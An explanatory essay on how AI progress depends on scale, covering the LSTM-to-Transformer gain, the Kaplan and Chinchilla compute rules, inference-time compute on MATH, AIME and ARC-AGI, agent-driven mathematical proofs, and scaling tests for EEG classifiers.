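### LSTMs against Transformers

The older network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a leading design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, whereas a Transformer can directly access each earlier token in its window.

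Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters, and Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, on the same collection of web text. They built the Transformers in two versions, one with modern components and one with four components from the early years. For each kind of network they searched for good learning rates at several sizes. They then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the part that no model can remove, and fitted power laws to the best results at each amount of compute:

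| Network | Exponent | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an adjusted loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach a better loss of 2.5. Extrapolating to the amounts of compute that developers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. By the formula above, the gain grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9.

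The two Transformers, by contrast, have exponents so close that the modern version's advantage would less than double between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP. Changing the optimizer hardly affected the exponent either. This fits what Hestness and colleagues found for most changes of architecture. The replacement of the LSTM looks like an important exception.

The Transformer was already well ahead of the older method in models that a university group could train in an afternoon, so a small trial would not have rejected it. Somebody who compared the two on a small computer in 2017 would have chosen correctly but badly underestimated how much the choice would matter later.

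### Where the 88% comes from

To reconstruct the whole gain up to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of that year. They got a total of about 3,360, made up of three factors:

- 352 for replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer, sized by the rule that OpenAI published in 2020
- 3.7 for replacing that rule with the one that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022
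- 2.6 for everything else, most of it an estimate from other people's work

Because the factors multiply, the way to divide the credit is by their logarithms:

(log 352 + log 3.7) / log 3,360 = (2.55 + 0.57) / 3.53 = 0.88

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and one of them, the Transformer, accounts for 72%. The benefit of both changes depends on scale. At 10^16 FLOP, by the same calculation, better methods might have brought a gain of only about a factor of 20 over the period, less than the factor of 32 that a decade of faster chips would bring.

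This may help explain why researchers disagree about compute. In the CSET survey, heavy users of compute attributed more of the field's progress to it than light users did. If the gains from new methods depended on scale, researchers with small budgets saw less progress and could honestly report that.

The estimate of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. This gap is less troubling than it looks, because the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the estimate may be too high by a factor of about ten. For the same reason, a total close to 22,000 would not prove much.

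### The 2020 rule for dividing compute

The factor of 3.7 comes from dividing compute between model size and data in the wrong proportion, and here a small trial did hide the better choice. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied this division using models that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. Large models learned more from each token than small ones. They concluded that developers should train very large models and stop well before the models had learned all they could. They estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as C^0.27, where C is compute. With a billion times the compute, a developer would build a model 3.7 million times larger and use only 270 times the text.

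Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the same exponents in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for four lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes within each. At every budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the best size was the one with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted a formula for the loss to all the runs.

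| Estimate | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Hoffmann: best size along training runs | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Hoffmann: fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Hoffmann: fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Chinchilla, built to test whether parameters and training data should grow in equal proportion, was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 had been trained on 1.7, Gopher on 1.1 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 0.5.

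### Why the first estimate was wrong

One cause was the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers normally lower it over the course of a run, and the model improves a good deal as they do. Kaplan and colleagues planned most runs to last 250,000 steps, or about 130 billion tokens, and used losses from partway through to judge shorter training. But a model stopped early still has a high learning rate, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that it does worse than one whose schedule was planned to end there. Short runs therefore looked less useful than they were. Because small compute budgets allow only short runs, the best model for a small budget seemed smaller than it was. As a result, the best size seemed to grow faster with compute than it really does.

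Kaplan and colleagues had tested different learning-rate schedules and reported that the choice made little difference to models trained to convergence, the point where learning has nearly stopped, but they recommended stopping training long before then.

Gundlach and colleagues cite two later studies, by Porian and colleagues and by Pearce and Song, which traced the error to small models, a fixed warm-up and uncounted parameters. Warm-up is the opening stretch of a run, in which the learning rate rises from zero. In 2020 it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters needs only 200 million tokens, so its training would have ended before the warm-up did. This again penalised short runs at small budgets.

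The uncounted parameters were in the embedding table, which covered about 50,000 different tokens. Kaplan and colleagues left them out because the curves then looked much cleaner. The omission hardly matters for large models, but one of their small models had 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its embedding table. One of their largest models was 3,750 times as big as that one without embeddings and under 230 times as big with them. A rule fitted to counts that leave out embeddings will overestimate how fast models should grow.

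Hoffmann and colleagues also noticed that the relation between compute and the best model size curves slightly towards smaller models as compute grows. A straight line fitted to small models will therefore overestimate the best size for large compute budgets.

None of this would have shown up in a direct comparison at the scale of the early experiments. Gundlach and colleagues took the fitted formula of 2022 as correct and worked out how much more efficient the 2022 rule is than the 2020 rule. Their equation gives these values:

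| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from the 2022 rule |
|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.07 |
| 10^19 | 1.01 |
| 10^20 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

At 10^19 FLOP the two rules recommend almost the same model, so trying both at that scale would have given no one a reason to switch. At the scale of Gopher, 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, the equation gives a factor of 14 between their recommendations. The table assumes that developers followed the old rule exactly, and it is unclear how many did. By the same conversion, the old rule would have given Gopher about 800 billion parameters and 120 billion tokens. Its developers used only 280 billion parameters, so they wasted less than the equation suggests.

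A fairly small experiment could have revealed the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the two recommended model sizes at 10^21 FLOP, less than a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Gopher, and found a clear advantage for theirs. Varying the length of training in the original experiments would have taken even less compute, but someone would first have had to suspect that training length mattered.

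The new rule of 20 tokens per parameter is approximate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the ratio stays constant only if loss falls at nearly the same rate with model size as with data. Hoffmann's group fitted a formula in which the two rates differ. For Gopher's compute budget, it gives an optimal size of 40 billion parameters rather than 70 billion, or about 60 tokens per parameter. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions another study in which higher-quality text lowered the optimal ratio.

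The rule also counts only the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. They do this because smaller models take less compute to run, but someone who compared their tokens per parameter with the figure of 20 might think they had repeated the mistake of 2020 in reverse.

### How far small experiments can reach

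The case for scale-dependent improvement rests heavily on extrapolation. The largest LSTM in the MIT experiments used about 10^17 FLOP, by the usual estimate of training compute, and the reconstruction for 2023 extends to over 100,000 times that amount. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by an author of the 22,000 estimate, objected to extrapolating so far and to relying too much on one paper. It added that the lead researcher had been short of compute.

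Even the factor of 29 seems to be an extrapolation beyond the data, because the published fit implies that an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach an adjusted loss of 2.5. At 10^17 FLOP the advantage is closer to 15. That is still about twice the advantage at the higher loss, so the advantage grows even without the extrapolation, though the later figures depend on it.

Extrapolating that far makes the total very sensitive to small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents 25% larger or smaller, holding the loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of it, so their 88% share is more robust than the total of 3,360, though both estimates assume that the curves stay straight.

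The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM, which had only one layer. The researchers tried two layers and got worse results at every size, with a flatter curve, but deeper LSTMs might still do better in much larger models. They did improve the LSTM by removing dropout, the customary technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training. This lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they passed the training signal back through only 32 tokens at a time, although each passage had 128, which may have kept the LSTM from learning longer connections. They also admit that better settings might give the LSTM a steeper curve. The whole field took years to find the best way to scale Transformers, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs.

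Two other estimates roughly agree with the 77-fold gain. Ho's group had put the gain from the Transformer at 60-fold, and Sanderson and colleagues put it at 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 FLOP. A 2021 study of speech also found a steeper curve for Transformers than for LSTMs. But nobody seems to have repeated the language experiment with larger models.

The closest available comparison is a separate experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. Newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7 and newer text a gain of 12. Every recipe used a Transformer, so the modest gain from recipes agrees with the MIT results. The gain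 from text is harder to reconcile with them because the 88% figure excludes better data. If data contributed as much over the full history, the share due to the two scale-dependent changes would be smaller.

Patel and Han also suggest that compute-equivalent gain does not measure the main benefit of many new recipes. Large training runs tend to break down, for example when the numbers inside the network grow out of control. A component that prevents this may have no measurable effect on a small model that would have trained without trouble anyway, yet make a run with a thousand times the compute possible.

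Some of the MIT group's assumptions may hide further scale-dependence. The group assumed that mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token, give a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, though their estimates differ widely. One put the gain at 7 at 10^22 FLOP, and the other put it at 20 at only 10^20 FLOP. Forethought also argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably needs a certain scale, because training has nothing to reward if the model never solves a problem. Nobody has measured how the gain from this kind of reinforcement learning changes with compute.

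Small trials can also make a method look too good. Careful filtering of text helps small models, which have little capacity to spare, but Patel and Han suspect that large ones do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought mentions a paper that found this effect. With enough compute, it was best not to filter at all. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Laboratories discover these failures because they scale up the methods that win small trials. They rarely scale up the losers, so nobody knows how many would have done well at large scale.

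### Progress compared with what

When a new method's advantage depends on scale, the measured speed of progress depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute, and invents nothing. The developer's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as scale increases, but it is always twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

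In this example, all of the growth in efficiency by the first measure comes from adding compute to an old idea. Someone who sees that growth may wrongly conclude that researchers are supplying a steady flow of ideas and that compute matters less than it used to. Someone who uses the ordinary Transformer as the baseline may make the opposite mistake and conclude that methods have stopped mattering, although the whole advantage over the LSTM depends on one change of method.

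### Did growing compute shape the methods?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept that past algorithmic improvements have helped more at large scale. They describe an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms then raise capability only until A reaches T, after which further improvements have no effect unless compute increases.

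But they also suggest another reading of the same history, in which researchers found methods suited to large scale perhaps because compute was growing and researchers wanted ways to use it. A field that expects to stay short of compute has little incentive to look for such methods, and could not confirm that they worked if it found them. It might instead keep getting better at using small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for innovation that responds in this way to which resources are scarce or plentiful.

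Both accounts predict the scaling curves, so the curves cannot show which account is right. The accounts differ about what would have happened if compute had stopped growing in 2017, and nobody can run that experiment. The small gains at 10^16 FLOP might mean that there were few improvements to find at that scale, or that few people looked hard for them. Moravec's robot maps slightly favour the second explanation, since his group found its shortcuts while working with slow machines.

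If the economists are right, the historical record is a poor guide for fields whose compute has not been growing. Researchers in those fields will have had no reason to develop methods that need a lot of compute, so they can infer very little from the absence of such methods about whether more compute would help.

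## Mathematics benchmarks and computation at answer time

In 2021 the best language models solved fewer than one in ten problems from school mathematics competitions, and making the models larger hardly helped. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) extrapolated from this trend that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40% of the problems, but a model with 62 billion parameters reached that score in 2022.

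### The estimate of 10^35 parameters

The MATH dataset contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. Each has a single final answer, so a computer can mark it. Few can be solved with a standard classroom procedure. Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to some university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

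The researchers took four sizes of GPT-2, trained them on 23 gigabytes of mathematical exercises, and then trained them on MATH's own training problems:

| Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

The largest model is 15 times the size of the smallest, so the gain for each tenfold increase is

(6.9 − 5.4) / log₁₀(15) = 1.5 / 1.18 ≈ 1.28 points

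Raising accuracy from 6.9% to 40% requires a gain of 33.1 points. At 1.28 points per tenfold increase in parameters, that would take about 26 such increases, bringing a model with 1.5 billion parameters to about 10^35. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and wrote that the field would need "new algorithmic advancements".

The figure is much less certain than it looks. With 5,000 test problems, chance alone moves each score by about a third of a point, so the true gain between the smallest and largest models could plausibly be as little as 0.6 points, which implies over 10^70 parameters, or as much as 2.4, which implies about 10^25. The assumed shape of the curve matters even more. If each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the odds of a right answer by a constant factor, which makes the curve S-shaped, the same two scores imply about 10^19 parameters. Even that is tens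 of millions of times the size of GPT-3, so enlarging the same kind of model was hopeless on any of these assumptions.

### Two warnings in the same paper

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2%, slightly less than the smallest GPT-2, although it was more than a thousand times larger. The GPT-2 model had trained on mathematical exercises. GPT-3 had not, because OpenAI's interface did not allow so much extra training, and it saw only eight solved problems before each question. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 did about as well as a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training, so the exercises helped about as much as a roughly 130-fold increase in size. Mathematics makes up little of the text on the internet, and these models had not seen enough of it.

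The other warning was that writing out a solution before answering could make a model less accurate. Every MATH problem comes with a worked solution, and training on these solutions raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy from 6.3% to 6.9%. But when that model wrote out its own solution before answering, its accuracy fell to 5.3%. The researchers suspected that an early mistake made the later steps wrong. Even when a GPT-2 with 0.7 billion parameters was given the whole correct solution except the final answer, it got only about 40% right.

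Anyone who tried using more compute at answer time with these models would therefore have found that it made the answers worse. Hendrycks and colleagues still expected that written working could help once it no longer confused the models.

### Minerva

In June 2022, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues presented Google's Minerva in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They built it by further training three sizes of PaLM, a general language model, on 38.5 billion tokens, nearly all from scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. They processed the web pages to keep the formulas intact.

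They also tried majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers to the same problem. This works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong, so wrong answers seldom match. They sampled 256 answers per problem from each of the two smaller models and 64 from the largest.

| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
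| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

In the PaLM column, making the model about 60 times larger added 7.3 points. Extending the GPT-2 trend line to 540 billion parameters gives about 10%, and PaLM scored 8.8%. PaLM, unlike the GPT-2 models, had no special mathematical training, but the 2021 trend line was still a fair guide to what size alone would achieve.

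Mathematical text added the most, raising the smallest model's score by 12.6 points, the middle one's by 23.2 and the largest one's by 24.8. The smallest Minerva easily beat the largest PaLM, although its entire training took about 2% as much compute. The table probably understates the benefit of size, because the largest Minerva might have gained more if it had trained on as much mathematical text as the others. It trained on 26 billion tokens of that text, compared with 109 billion for the middle model.

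Voting added between 11 and 17 points. With it, the 62-billion-parameter model beat a single answer from the 540-billion-parameter model by almost 10 points, so compute at answer time could make up for a large difference in size. But the benefit soon levelled off, and voting over 64 answers gave 97% of the accuracy of voting over many more.

The effect of written-out steps is harder to isolate, because the models wrote out their working for all the MATH scores in the table. Writing out steps was not enough for a high score, since the smallest PaLM did so and scored only 1.5%. The steps also increase inference compute. Minerva could write up to 512 tokens for each answer, whereas GPT-3 was limited to 20 in the earlier tests.

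With mathematical text and voting, the same 60-fold increase in size added 24.9 points instead of 7.3, more than three times the gain. But it improved the odds of a correct answer less, multiplying them by only three for Minerva with voting, compared with about six for PaLM. Near zero, a big improvement in odds hardly changes the score. Both effects are real, and which one matters depends on whether someone wants to understand the model or use it.

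The scores do not seem to come from memorised answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with high agreement, searched the mathematical web pages for matching text, and found none of the problems among the closest matches. Changing the wording or numbers in 20 problems did not clearly lower accuracy. However, in another sample, they found faulty reasoning behind about 8% of the right answers.

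### Did mathematics need new algorithms?

Minerva had the same architecture as PaLM and was also trained to predict the next token. Its developers described the dataset as their main novelty. Asking the model to write out its steps and choosing its most common answer were recent ideas in 2022, but neither required changing the model.

If "algorithmic advancements" covers any change of method, Hendrycks and colleagues were right that the field needed some. PaLM was over 300 times the size of their largest GPT-2 and still scored under 9%, which is good evidence for that. But they also predicted that strong performance would take "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs", which overstates what Google did. They had already found and measured the most valuable ingredient when they trained on mathematical exercises, but they lacked a large model to try it on. Forecasters who considered MATH in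 2021 also expected much slower progress.

The claim was about "bigger versions of today's Transformers" and was conditional on the trend continuing, so it was not a misdiagnosis, but someone who remembers only the 10^35 figure could easily turn it into one.

Minerva's results also suggested that voting made poor use of the model's answers. For 84.5% of problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter model's 256 answers was right. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the figure at over 68% after allowing for lucky guesses, but voting found the right answer for only 43.4% of problems. The share of problems with at least one right answer also kept rising as the model made more attempts, long after voting had stopped improving. Better ways to reason or to choose among answers could therefore have improved the results considerably.

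### Search in poker

Chess programs had depended on inference compute for decades, and the Belle experiments had measured how much each extra ply of search improved play. Poker programs instead worked out a complete strategy in advance by playing against themselves an enormous number of times, then looked up each move almost instantly. Developers improved them by computing larger and more detailed strategies.

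Noam Brown, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on one of these programs, Claudico, which lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. Brown noticed that the professionals sometimes stopped to think about a difficult hand, while Claudico used hardly any computation during play. He began to study what would happen if a program could search during play, which means working out a more detailed strategy for the situation it was in.

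He has said that about 20 seconds of search improved play as much as making the stored strategy 100,000 times larger. That comparison is an extrapolation, because nobody built the larger strategy. But the next program, Libratus, used search, and in 2017 it convincingly beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands.

Others had tried some planning in poker before. Brown has said that researchers generally neglected it partly because the yearly contest limited how much computation a program could use during play, which gave them less incentive to pursue it. Search also made experiments slower and more expensive. He thought the main reason was that people underestimated how much difference search would make. Comparing programs under the contest's rules could not have shown them how large the difference was.

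The lesson was hard to apply to language. A poker program has a list of legal moves and can calculate who wins at the end, but a program that writes text has no such list and usually no definite score. Mathematics problems with known answers at least provide a score.

### OpenAI's o1

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a language model that produces a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded successful reasoning, and the model learned to break problems down, detect its mistakes and try another approach when the first one failed. In 2021, GPT-2 had done worse when it wrote out its working because it could not recover from an early error.

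OpenAI published two curves for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition harder than most of MATH. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the compute used in reinforcement learning, and it rose in a similar way with the compute used to answer. The 2024 results also show how much depends on how a developer spends the inference compute:

| Model and way of answering | AIME 2024 score |
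|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one answer | 12% |
| o1, one answer | 74% |
| o1, voting among 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, a trained scorer choosing among 1,000 answers | 93% |

On MATH itself, o1 scored about 95% and GPT-4o about 60%.

Proofs are harder to combine than numerical answers because two correct proofs rarely match word for word, so they can't be counted as votes. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) describes one solution, used by MathArena, a group that tests models on new competitions. MathArena had models write 32 proofs of each problem and judge them against one another in a knockout tournament, and said this significantly improved performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, reported getting a gold-medal score from the standard Gemini 2.5 Pro model without further training, just by changing how it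 ran.

Experimental models from Google and OpenAI also reached gold-medal standard that year, solving five of the six problems. Epoch AI thought this showed little new ability. The five problems were no harder than some that earlier models could solve, and no system solved the sixth, which was exceptionally difficult. If that is right, the extra computation mainly made the models more reliable on problems of a difficulty they could already handle.

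### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the ARC-AGI benchmark in 2019 to test whether a program can pick up a new skill from a few examples. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles fairly easy.

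GPT-3 scored 0% on the ARC benchmark in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5% in 2024. Many people, including the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, took this as evidence that larger models would not learn to reason about unfamiliar problems. Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 to encourage new ideas. The best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during the contest, but nobody won the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the organisers' report, called this "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist".

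The report came out in December 2024, and by the end of that month OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with much more computation. The comparison was not quite fair, since o3 had trained on some of the public puzzles and the prize's rules excluded commercial models and limited computing power. But because of those rules, the failure of the contest entries was little evidence of what a large model could do with a large computing budget.

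There had already been a hint. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, keep those that reproduced the examples, and revise the promising ones. This raised a model that scored 5% when answering directly to about 43%. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) puts the cost at around $400 a puzzle. Better methods soon made such scores much cheaper. These figures come from that paper and from a survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026):

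| System on ARC-AGI-1 | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| o3, 6 attempts (2024) | 75.7% | $26 |
| o3, 1,024 attempts (2024) | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Grok 4, with evolving written instructions (2025) | 79.6% | $8.42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (by March 2026) | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (by March 2026) | 84.7% | $0.17 |

Spending 175 times as much on o3 halved its errors. The survey called this severe diminishing returns, which was accurate for that model. But within about 15 months, a different model came within three points of o3's best score at less than a twenty-thousandth of the price. Some of the saving must come from cheaper hardware and lower pricing rather than better methods. The trend is also based on few systems, since only 9 of the 80 papers in the survey reported both a cost and a score.

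A second version of the benchmark followed in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that its designers made the puzzles more complex to resist brute force. By early 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 54.2% at $15.72 a puzzle. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system built on GPT-5.2 that searched for solutions in several ways and compared the reasoning behind them. The system scored 72.9% at $38.99 a puzzle. Its developers believed the official price overstated the computation it needed, because in their own trial 84% of requests to the model had failed and the system had to keep retrying.

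The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come with no instructions. A program has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing.

| Version | Released | Earlier score | Standing by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | At least 90.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24.03% (best 2025 contest entry) | 91.25% (best 2026 contest entry) |
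| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 30% (Claude Opus 5 alone, August 2026) | 72.56% in the contest, 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a special setup |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results. Four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the grand prize threshold, and the winning programs can all run offline. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) names Yi-Chia Chen as the winner.

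On ARC-AGI-3, scores depended heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise at the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a long-standing problem in graph theory. The official harness discarded the model's earlier reasoning. OpenAI let the model keep that reasoning and condense its history when it grew too long, and the score tripled. Efficiency also improved, so the gain did not come simply from using more computation.

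NVIDIA (2026) reported a similar jump, from 30% to 100%, when it placed Claude Opus 5 inside a more elaborate agent system. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in a run that cost $26,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It scored 99.9% with another setup, which ARC Prize calls a Provider Adapter (EconoTimes, October 2026). A low score may therefore reflect how testers ran a model more than the model's ability, which is also a problem for safety evaluations.

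Chollet had good reason to doubt that larger models answering directly would ever solve his puzzles, and he had long recommended some kind of search at answer time. The years of low scores came from one way of using compute, and nobody had yet tried the others at scale, so it was a mistake to treat those scores as evidence about scaling in general.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

By 2026 AI systems were solving open research problems. Smithsonian Magazine mentions an internal OpenAI model that solved a problem Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize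 Problems* (2026) called it by far the most important proof an AI model had yet produced.

About 10,000 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own part of the task, found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to turn it into a form that Lean, a proof-checking program, could verify. According to OpenAI figures quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem alone. Minerva had generated 256 answers of up to 512 tokens each for a MATH problem, which is at most about 131,000 tokens, or roughly a millionth as many.

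Either this huge amount of inference compute or the new model could explain the proof. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", the best model the company had released. In a thread announcing the result, OpenAI called the new model a "step-function improvement" and said it was still being trained. To separate the two causes, somebody would have to give the same problem to 10,000 copies of an older model and to a handful of copies of the new one. Both might fail, as in the invented example where neither a new method nor more compute helped much alone.

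People also contributed by passing useful ideas from one group of agents to another, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), which identifies them as OpenAI researchers. The company had started the project after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a $1 million award. Knowing that a solution probably exists helps a company decide where to spend its money.

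One rumour turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. They had worked on related problems for almost a year, making heavy use of publicly available AI models, and made their breakthrough in mid-August. Their experience suggests that the problem did not require 10,000 agents, at least with two experts in charge. A dispute over credit followed. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but that it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

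The project also attempted several problems at once, with no guarantee of solving any of them. Agents wrote about 300 billion tokens in total, more than half of them on questions other than Navier–Stokes, including the remaining Millennium problems. Willison calculated that the total would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes part comes to about $6.5 million.

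### The search for high-rank elliptic curves

Another effort in 2026, on elliptic curves, combined AI with extensive searching and had more limited results. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians want to know which solutions have both x and y as fractions. The rank of a curve is, roughly, the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is a highest possible rank.

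In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* recounted the search for curves of high rank. Noam Elkies of Harvard University found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006. The record stood for 18 years, until he and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026, Alpöge and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. They had used Claude, which beat the old record in days, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Since then, people using AI have found thousands more such curves.

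Progress then slowed. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist who took part, estimated that he and others had searched about 10^19 curves. They had found three of rank at least 32 and none higher.

All the new curves came from Elkies's 2006 technique for finding promising curves by slicing a particular surface. Li has found several more surfaces that work in the same way, so the method has improved a little. But such a search can't settle whether ranks have a limit, because a new record shows only that one more value is possible, and a failed search proves nothing about the curves that nobody examined. Blair Butler, who helped find one of the record curves, told Quanta Magazine that the question seems to need "some kind of genuine new idea". Butler's collaborator Lewis Combes had half expected a new record every week after August, which would have suggested that somebody had a secret method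 for reaching any rank, but saw no hint of such a method.

More computation would probably find more curves of rank 32, and perhaps one of rank 33. The number of curves searched so far has no bearing on whether more computation could also help someone find the missing idea.

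## Tests that look for unused capacity to scale

When results plateau, researchers can test whether their current method is wasting compute or data. Each of the five main tests has revealed room for improvement where a plain scaling curve looked flat, but each can also mislead.

### Changing the method a little

The most direct check is to make modest changes to the method, measure a scaling curve for each version and see whether the fitted floor moves. If it does, the method caused at least part of the old floor, as it did for object detectors and recommendation systems.

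An EEG records the brain's electrical activity, and researchers have long written programs to judge whether a recording is normal. On the standard collection of about 3,000 recordings from one American hospital, accuracy had stalled at around 87%, and some researchers blamed inconsistent labelling by doctors. Poziomska, Dovgialo and colleagues (2024), in *Quantity versus Diversity*, tried 11 programs on that collection and found no statistically significant difference between them. They then used up to 55,787 recordings from 39 hospitals, and the programs drew apart. The score here is the AUC, the probability that a program rates a random abnormal recording as more suspicious than a random normal one. Because this score rises as programs improve, the fitted limit is a ceiling:

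| Program | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|
| Small network, trained on six-second pieces | 83.6% |
| The same network, trained further on whole recordings | 87.5% |
| Decision trees using hand-built features | 87.1% |
| Transformer | 89.9% |
| Three programs combined | 91.3% |

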